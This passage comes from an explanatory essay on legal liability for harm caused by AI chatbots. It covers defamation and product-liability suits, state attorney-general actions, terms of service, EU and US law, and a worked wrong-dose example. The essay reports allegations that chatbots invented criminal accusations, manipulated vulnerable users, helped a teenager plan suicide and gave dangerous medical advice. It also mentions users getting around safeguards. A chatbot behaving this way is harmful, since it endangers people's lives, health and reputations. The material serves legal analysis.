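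Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has sued Google for defamation over statements by its AI tools. He says he first complained to the company in December 2023, when its Bard chatbot falsely linked him to a white supremacist. His suit lists 22 later statements, from August to October 2025, including accusations that he committed rape, had a criminal record and abused an ex-wife who doesn't exist. Google hasn't claimed that any of them are true. It told the court that Starbuck had deliberately misused the tools to produce them and hadn't named anyone who was misled (Brittain, 2025, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer’s AI defamation lawsuit*).

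On 24 July 2026 a Delaware Superior Court judge refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). She stressed that the legal standard at this stage is low. She had to assume that Starbuck's allegations were true, and he needed only a possible route to winning, not a probable one. Google had assumed for its motion that an AI output can be defamatory, so she didn't have to decide that question. Google says its tools carry a disclaimer, but Starbuck's complaint doesn't mention one.

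Starbuck alleges that false statements about him reached 2,843,917 people. That figure came from Google's AI, and Google replied that he can't claim the tool routinely produces falsehoods and also rely on its output. The objection is fair, but Google has records that could provide a better number, and Starbuck can ask for them if the case continues.

James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, is suing Google in Illinois. He alleges that AI Overviews said he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women and cited a Wikipedia article that did not contain that claim. A federal judge let part of his case proceed in September 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he added new examples in October and alleges that the false statements continued until at least late September, long after he had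 told Google about them.

The repeated complaints could be important. Walters never asked for a correction, so a company can say it didn't know what its model would tell a stranger about him. That excuse is weaker once the victim has reported the false statement to the company and the product keeps repeating it.

### A chatbot as a product

Defamation law covers harm to reputation, so people who say a chatbot injured them or led to a relative's death mostly rely on negligence and product liability. Product liability can apply even when a company wasn't negligent, but American law traditionally applies it to physical goods, not to services or ideas. The companies have therefore argued that a chatbot isn't a product. In the EU, new liability rules settle this question by covering software.

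The leading American decision is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in Florida in 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters. Garcia alleged that the app had drawn him into a dependent and sexualised relationship and its makers had released it to children without adequate safeguards. The company argued, among other things, that the US Constitution protected the chatbot's words as speech.

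In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead. She wasn't prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. She held that the app was a product where Garcia's claims concerned defects in its design, such as poor age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas or expressions in the conversations. Claims against Google, which Garcia said had contributed to the technology, also went ahead.

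The distinction would matter to the man with the swollen calf. If the app hid a warning about clots behind a button, he could call that a design defect. If the model wrote that he could wait until Monday, the company would say his complaint was about words, not design. He might reply that those words resulted from a design choice, the instruction to keep answers short. No court has settled to what extent that argument would succeed.

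The Garcia case won't answer the question either, because Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. The settlement avoided a trial, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

### The California cases against OpenAI

The largest group of similar cases is now in San Francisco, where a state court is handling many suits against OpenAI together as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. The advocacy group Tech Justice Law had filed a dozen complaints against OpenAI in California by October 2026. It then filed four more, which it expects to be added to the San Francisco cases.

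Tech Justice Law (2026) describes three of the new lawsuits, giving only the plaintiffs' side. Mathias Habib's father alleges that ChatGPT, unprompted, drew his healthy 15-year-old son into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering, and that the boy then died by suicide. Mariah Hill and Garrett Works allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT left them with psychosis, from which they are recovering. Hill had wanted to communicate with someone who had died, and Works had wanted a reliable source of information. The suits accuse OpenAI of releasing a defective product that exploits users' vulnerabilities to keep them talking.

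OpenAI set out its main defences in November 2025, in an earlier San Francisco suit by the parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16. His parents allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It said that he had shown signs of risk for years before he used ChatGPT, that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had got around its safeguards. It also pointed to its terms of service, which bar minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and tell users not to rely on its answers as their only source of truth.

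Both accounts of the conversations could be largely accurate. A chatbot could give the right advice 100 times and still do serious harm with a few other answers, so a jury would have to read the conversations as a whole rather than count good and bad replies. The argument about safeguards could also work against OpenAI if a 16-year-old found them easy to get around.

Two other suits against OpenAI in California's state courts concern medical advice. In one, a Florida pastor alleges that inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to put off care until he had a massive clot in his lungs, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. The same could happen to the man with the calf. To win, the pastor will probably have to show that the advice resulted from carelessness or a defect, that he would otherwise have gone to a doctor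 sooner, and that earlier treatment would have prevented the clot. He can use the chat record to prove what ChatGPT told him, but not what he would have done without it. OpenAI could cite the trial by Bean and colleagues, in which people without a chatbot chose the right level of care no more often than people with one.

The other case may have a simpler chain of events. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy are suing over her death. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure drug that was keeping her alive, and in effect practised medicine without a licence. If she followed such a schedule, her parents don't have to speculate about whether she would have seen a doctor that week, but they still have to prove that the schedule caused her death.

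### When the safety claim is itself on trial

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. The suits share lawyers and long identical passages. Florida had brought a similar suit in June. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the main charge is that OpenAI claimed without basis that its products were safe when they were in fact harmful. The states also object to claims that ChatGPT is generally "trustworthy and reliable".

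The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged violence, suicide and delusions, and gave dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. They say OpenAI put up a façade of safety, citing its largely abandoned non-profit status, an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, and age ratings of 12+ and 13+ for its app. They also accuse it of rushing from one model to the next with too little safety testing. Other claims concern the collection of children's data. The complaints also cite the Hugging Face break-in, and Iowa has added a separate count about testing AI agents. None of these allegations has gone to trial.

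State suits over deceptive claims come closest to addressing whether a company may call an untested or poorly tested product safe. An injured user has to link a specific answer to a specific injury, while a state can focus on what the company told the public and what it knew at the time.

Long-standing policy at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim about its product before making it. Without one, the claim can be deceptive even if it later turns out to be true. Many states look to the FTC for guidance in applying their own consumer protection laws, although the details differ. A company could therefore be held liable for an unsupported safety claim without proof that the product was unsafe.

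The policy doesn't generally require an independent check, and a company's own tests can be a reasonable basis if they are good enough. OpenAI could point to HealthBench and to its published results on conversations about suicide. The states could reply with tests by Mount Sinai researchers in which ChatGPT Health's crisis banner failed to appear. OpenAI could also argue that "safe" is too vague to be a factual claim, since American law tolerates some general boasting. That defence would work better for a slogan than for an age rating or a statement to parents about a particular safeguard.

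In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character Technologies, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions. The orders were for a study, and the agency did not accuse the companies of wrongdoing. CBS News reported that in October 2026 the FTC confirmed it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an investigation of possible consumer protection violations. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Later that month, Axios reported that it had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A subpoena doesn't mean that a company has broken the law. But the FTC can compel companies to hand over internal records, which outside testers normally see only if a company invites them in.

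### People who never sue

The number of lawsuits is a very poor measure of how often AI products harm people. There could be ten lawsuits because half of 20 injured people sued, or because one in a thousand of 10,000 did. The number can also rise because lawyers are looking for clients or because people have learned from a famous case that they can sue, even if the product is getting safer.

False accusations probably make up so much of the case law because the victims can find them. Starbuck and Keene could collect and date the statements about themselves, while someone with a clot may never connect it with a chatbot's answer. Cost also affects which claims are brought. Moffatt recovered less than a lawyer would probably have charged, and could bring the claim only because British Columbia has a cheap tribunal where people represent themselves.

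Some victims get a correction and may want nothing more. UTS (2026) describes a Sydney newspaper illustrator who drew a picture for a story about the disappearance of a three-year-old girl in 1970. Google's AI summary took the illustrator's name from the picture credit and presented it as the name of the alleged murderer. Google quickly corrected the error. If the illustrator never sues, no court will ask how many people read the summary before it was corrected, or how many other illustrators have been misidentified in the same way.

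Courts also hear almost nothing about people a chatbot has helped. The woman whom ChatGPT correctly told to go to hospital has no reason to sue, so even a record of every lawsuit couldn't show whether the product did more harm than good.

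## How laws and contracts assign responsibility

In their terms of service, AI companies usually try to make the user bear the loss from a wrong answer. Legislators can override such terms, and the European Union has largely done so for physical injury.

### What users agree to

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover ChatGPT users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, make users responsible for checking outputs. Users "must evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness" before using or sharing it. They agree not to treat it as a substitute for professional advice and to use it at their "sole risk". OpenAI supplies the service "as is" and doesn't promise that it is accurate.

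The terms also forbid uses that many people probably consider normal. Users may not use output about a person for purposes that could have a legal or material effect on that person, such as making medical decisions. Under a literal reading, a woman who asks ChatGPT whether her father needs an ambulance, and acts on the answer, has broken the contract. A court might not give that clause much weight, since OpenAI also offers features made for health questions.

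OpenAI's terms limit its total liability to the greater of $100 or what the user paid in the previous 12 months. That comes to $100 for a free user and $240 for someone who pays $20 a month. Most disputes go to a private arbitrator unless the user opts out within 30 days of opening the account, though small claims can still go to court. Users also give up jury trials and class actions, which makes it harder for people with the same complaint to show a pattern. These terms apply only as far as the law allows, and they may not bind relatives who never accepted them.

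OpenAI's contract bars users from extracting output automatically, so a researcher who programs an ordinary account to ask 10,000 questions without OpenAI's permission breaks the contract. OpenAI can therefore tell users to check the answers while forbidding the most efficient way to check them in bulk.

Other companies use similar wording. According to TechDaily's *AI Companies Warn Users Not to Rely on AI Outputs*, Microsoft's October 2025 terms for Copilot described it as "for entertainment purposes only", and xAI tells users not to rely on its output as the truth. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes disclaimers by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as a way of shifting liability to users. It quotes the lawyer Brenda Leong, who thinks people have some responsibility to understand that the machine is not their doctor.

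Under OpenAI's *Service Terms*, health professionals who use ChatGPT for Healthcare must always verify its information and exercise independent judgement. Doctors can do this, but the consumer terms place much the same responsibility on people with no medical training, who did poorly at it in the trial by Bean and colleagues.

### Europe's new product liability rules

In the EU, terms like these will soon have much less effect when somebody is hurt. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024), it applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Each member state has to pass national laws to implement it.

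The directive imposes strict liability, so an injured person doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. It now counts software as a product and names AI systems as an example. It covers software that runs on a phone or in the cloud, whether or not the user pays for it, as long as a company supplies it commercially.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect. Courts have to consider foreseeable use, including some misuse, so a company can't judge its chatbot's safety only by the uses it recommends. A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm. The lift manufacturer in Matthias's example therefore couldn't avoid liability by arguing that it couldn't have predicted what its machine would learn.

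The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised damage to psychological health, as well as some damage to property and data. The inclusion of psychological damage could matter for people who say a chatbot caused their psychosis. The directive doesn't cover financial loss alone, so neither Air Canada's customer nor the publishers in Munich could have used it.

The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which would be very hard for somebody with one saved conversation. The directive therefore makes proof easier in several ways:

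- Once the claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The company may have to compile a new document from records it already holds.
- The court presumes a defect if the company doesn't disclose what it should, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned.
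- If the product is defective and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court presumes the link.
- If proof is still excessively difficult because the technology is complex, the claimant needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. Someone suing over an AI system doesn't have to explain how it works.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available, although member states may remove this defence for some products. A company that never looked for wrong doses can't use its ignorance as a defence, because what it knew is irrelevant. If an outsider found the fault with an ordinary account and a list of questions, the defence would probably fail.

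The disclosure rules cover evidence that a company already has, but they don't clearly require it to run tests it hasn't run. A company that tested nothing may have little to hand over beyond its conversation records.

No contract can limit or exclude this liability towards an injured person, so a $100 cap would have no effect on the claim.

Chatbots on the EU market before the new rules remain under the old rules until the company substantially modifies them. Unless another safety law sets its own test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment didn't foresee, and either raises the risk or creates a different one. Replacing the model might qualify, but a small change of tone would not. Companies and claimants could argue for years about the updates in between, and testing the chatbot as it was before and after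 an update would provide useful evidence.

### A defect or mere information

All of this helps the user only if a wrong answer can make a chatbot defective, and the directive leaves that unclear. One of its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles) states that information is not a product and that the rules shouldn't apply to the content of digital files such as e-books.

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, had reached a similar result for a newspaper. On 31 December 2016 an Austrian paper, the *Kronen-Zeitung*, printed a herbal expert's advice on treating rheumatic pain with grated horseradish. The article told readers to leave it on for two to five hours when it should have said minutes. A reader left it on her ankle for about three hours and had a toxic skin reaction. The court's *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021) held that the newspaper was not a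 defective product, because the advice was a service and the paper was only its medium. The reader could still try other claims, such as one based on fault.

A chatbot company can argue that its case is the same as Krone. If a chatbot had told the reader to leave the horseradish on for three hours, she would have had the same burn. The software produced text, as it was built to do, and the injury happened because a person chose to act on it. Legislators knew about the Krone ruling when they wrote that information is not a product, and they could have made an exception for AI answers. There is also good reason for caution, because strict liability for information could make publishers liable for every honest mistake, and it seems odd to treat the same sentence differently because a machine wrote it.

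The claimant replies that a chatbot's software composes its answers, whereas a printed newspaper only carries text that people wrote. The advice about horseradish would have been just as wrong on a poster, because neither the paper nor the ink caused the mistake. If a chatbot tends to confuse hours with minutes, that tendency is a property of its software. The European Parliament and Council recognised that software can cause damage "through its execution", and a chatbot's software writes answers by executing. Their examples of information, e-books and media files, contain text or pictures that somebody fixed in advance.

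Other parts of the directive also support the claimant. The traffic data that a navigation system receives can count as a component of the product, although it is plainly information. A smoke alarm, which produces only a signal, is defective if it fails in its purpose of preventing damage. A health assistant sold as a way to recognise emergencies seems very similar. The sentence about information appears only in a recital, which can guide a court in reading the articles but can't override them. The binding definition of a product includes software and makes no exception for its output.

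Krone also interpreted the old directive. *Newspaper advice that causes damage is not covered* explains that the court started from a definition that covered only "movables" and not services. *Product Liability for Information products?* calls the court's answer correct but doesn't accept all the court's arguments for it.

The claimant's reading seems stronger for a health assistant than for a search tool that repeats one bad web page word for word, because the company behind such a search tool resembles a newspaper.

 

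The new product liability directive fits best where the software itself composed the mistake and makes it repeatedly. A single wrong sentence looks like bad information, but if an audit finds that a product gives a wrong dose in 1 of every 200 answers about medicines, the claimant can point to a property of the software. Showing that a better chatbot exists wouldn't be enough to prove a defect, but a measured failure rate would help a court decide how safe the public can expect the product to be. No court has yet applied the directive to a chatbot's answer.

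### Chatbots under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, a separate 2024 law, is meant to prevent harm and doesn't provide compensation. It sorts AI systems mainly by intended use. An ordinary consumer chatbot is not in the high-risk class. Since August 2026, its provider's main duty has been to make clear to people that they are dealing with an AI. Developers of general-purpose models have further duties, and those with the most capable models must evaluate and reduce large-scale risks. These rules don't require anyone to measure how often a chatbot gets a dose wrong.

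A health chatbot can be high-risk under the EU AI Act if it is intended to triage emergency patients or is part of a medical device that needs an outside body's approval. The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027 for listed uses such as triage, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, a company whose system is high-risk because it triages emergency patients can generally assess its own compliance. Outside approval comes mainly through the rules on medical devices.

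A product's intended use depends largely on what the company writes in its instructions and advertising. A company that sells a general assistant and tells people not to use it for medical decisions can argue that the assistant is outside the high-risk class, even if many people ask it about their symptoms. The delay also affects lawsuits, because breaching a mandatory safety rule can create a presumption that the product is defective, and fewer such rules apply for now.

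### One excuse fewer in California

The United States has no national equivalent of the EU directive. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars only one defence, that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It applies to defendants who developed, modified or used the AI. The tribunal in the Air Canada case had rejected a similar argument without such a statute.

AB 316 doesn't create a new right to compensation. The claimant still has to prove carelessness or a defect, and the company can still argue that the answer didn't cause the injury, that nobody could have foreseen it or that someone else was at fault. A pharmacy chain can no longer blame the chatbot, but it can blame the developer, and the developer can blame the chain's instructions. To decide between the two companies, a court needs records of what each part of the product did.

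### State laws on outside checking

California passed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026, and neither requires a company to have an audit. One of them, SB 813, creates a category of approved assessor called an independent verification organization (IVO). The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for approving IVOs. An IVO may take payment from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result. It can assess any AI system, so it could check a consumer chatbot's answers about medicines if the company asked. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the framework as voluntary.

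The bill's effect on lawsuits shrank as it went through the legislature. The March 2025 version gave companies civil immunity for harm caused by a certified AI product, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). By May, the bill offered only a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). In the final law, an audit that followed an approved standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. This is a clear improvement because, under the first version, an injured person could have lost a claim because a private body had approved the product, even if that body had never looked at the kind of answer that caused the injury.

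The legislature also dropped a useful plan for a state commission to set safety standards. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes the plan, which was in a June draft. One criterion was whether a system's risk was appropriate given its purpose, foreseeable misuse, the people affected, and the likelihood and severity of harm, which is close to asking whether the product is safe. The final law has no commission, and each IVO proposes its own measures when it applies for approval, so two IVOs could judge the same chatbot by different tests.

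The other California law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may sell or conduct the audits the law covers. The public can report misconduct by an auditor. SB 813 defines such an audit as a check of the internal controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law. If the same definition applies to AB 1405, hospital researchers who ask a chatbot about asthma probably won't have to register.

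From 2028, Illinois will require developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to hire an independent auditor every year. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) explains that the auditor checks whether the developer complies with the rules on its safety framework, a published plan for managing "catastrophic risks". The developer redacts the report itself before publishing it, and no state body has an explicit right to see the full version.

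The definition of catastrophic risk in Illinois's frontier AI law leaves out almost everything that a consumer chatbot is likely to get wrong. A single incident has to kill or badly injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion worth of property (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). It must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes that an AI commits without supervision, or a model escaping control. If a chatbot recommended the same fatal dose to 60 people in separate conversations, that wouldn't qualify. Injured people can't sue under the law, because only the attorney general can enforce it (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

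The Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Uncodified Acts* (2026) gave a legislative commission until 1 November 2026 to report on whether the state should have IVOs that assess AI products against standards for preventing personal injury and property damage. Personal injury would include harm from a wrong dose.

Connecticut will run a pilot in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five outside verifiers to check compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). The pilot starts on 1 July 2027, according to BABL AI (2026), which audits algorithms. Fathom, the group that also sponsored SB 813, calls the framework voluntary.

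| Measure | Must a company have a check? | Could the check cover everyday answers? | Effect of passing on a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | No | Yes, if the company asks for it | Relevant but not conclusive |
| California AB 1405 | No; it regulates auditors | Only as far as state law covers them | No protection in the official summary |
| Illinois | Yes, yearly from 2028, for the largest developers | No, only catastrophic risk | No right to sue under the Act; ordinary claims are separate |
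| Virginia | No, a study only | Yes, if the state adopts the idea | None |
| Connecticut | No, a voluntary pilot | Only as far as state law covers them | No protection in the official summary |

The only compulsory audit in the table therefore does not cover everyday answers, and the checks that could cover them are optional. DLA Piper mentions a bipartisan draft in Congress, the "Great American AI Act", under which the federal government would license IVOs and large developers would have to hire them. However, that proposal is also aimed at the developers of the most advanced models.

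### A wrong dose

Suppose a woman takes methotrexate for rheumatoid arthritis. The usual schedule is once a week, and taking the same dose every day can destroy bone marrow and kill. The label on the box has the right schedule, but she asks her pharmacy chain's free chatbot, which runs on another company's model, how often to take her tablets. It answers "once a day". Nine days later she is in hospital, and her medical bills and lost wages come to $60,000 if she lives in California or €60,000 if she lives in Austria.

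An auditor later asks the chatbot her question 200 times and gets the wrong schedule six times. Without the chain's instruction to keep answers short, the chatbot gives no wrong answers in another 200 attempts. If the instruction made no difference, the chance that all six errors would fall in the first 200 attempts is about 1.5 percent. The instruction probably caused the errors, which suggests that the chain is responsible rather than the developer.

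A contract claim in California would get her very little. If the chain's terms resemble OpenAI's, it never promised an accurate answer, so the audit's proof of a fault wouldn't help her, and she could recover at most $100. She has no contract with the developer.

To win a negligence claim, she has to show that the chain failed to take reasonable care and that this caused her injury. The chain will again rely on the liability cap in its terms. American courts often refuse to enforce such limits when public safety is at stake, but nobody can be sure how they would treat a pharmacy's free chatbot. If the cap fails and a jury puts 80 percent of the blame on the chain and 20 percent on her for ignoring the label, the chain pays her $48,000. If the jury also blamed the developer, California law would let her collect her medical costs and lost wages from either company.

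An audit's effect on her case would depend heavily on its date and on what it tested. If an auditor had reported the fault six months before she asked, and the chain had done nothing, she would have strong proof of carelessness. If an earlier audit had found no errors in 3,000 answers about doses, the chain could cite it as evidence of care, as SB 813 allows for audits that follow an approved standard. But that evidence would be weak if the chain had added the short-answer instruction after the audit. If the auditor had tested only the developer's bare model, the result would help the developer but be of almost no use to the chain. With no audit, she would have to pay an expert to test the product, and the expert would need the chain's records to reproduce it as it was that day.

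She could also bring a strict liability claim in California. If the court followed the Garcia ruling, she would have to base the claim on the app's design, not its words, and the replays would help her do that.

In Austria, under the new directive, she wouldn't have to prove carelessness. The chain counts as a manufacturer because its name is on the app, and the developer counts as the manufacturer of a component. If the model were defective, she could demand the whole sum from either of them, which would protect her if one went bankrupt. Since the replays point to the chain's instruction as the cause, the developer can probably avoid liability by showing that the fault lay in the chain's design. The court may reduce the award because of the label. The chain could also cite its advice to check answers as evidence that she was careless, though that advice couldn't exclude its liability.

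An AI developer and its business customer can still agree privately on who bears the final cost of a claim. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, for instance, make business customers responsible for all activities under their accounts. A developer with more bargaining power could also require the business customer to reimburse it for any claims. Such an agreement moves money between the companies but can't reduce what the injured person receives.

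Her Austrian claim would fail if the court treated the answer as mere information. She would then have to prove fault, like the newspaper reader with the burnt ankle, whose paper had also got a unit of time wrong.

Under any of these rules, an audit can't prove that she took the tablets daily because of the chatbot, since she might have misread the label. To prove that, she needs the saved conversation, its date and the number of tablets missing from the box.
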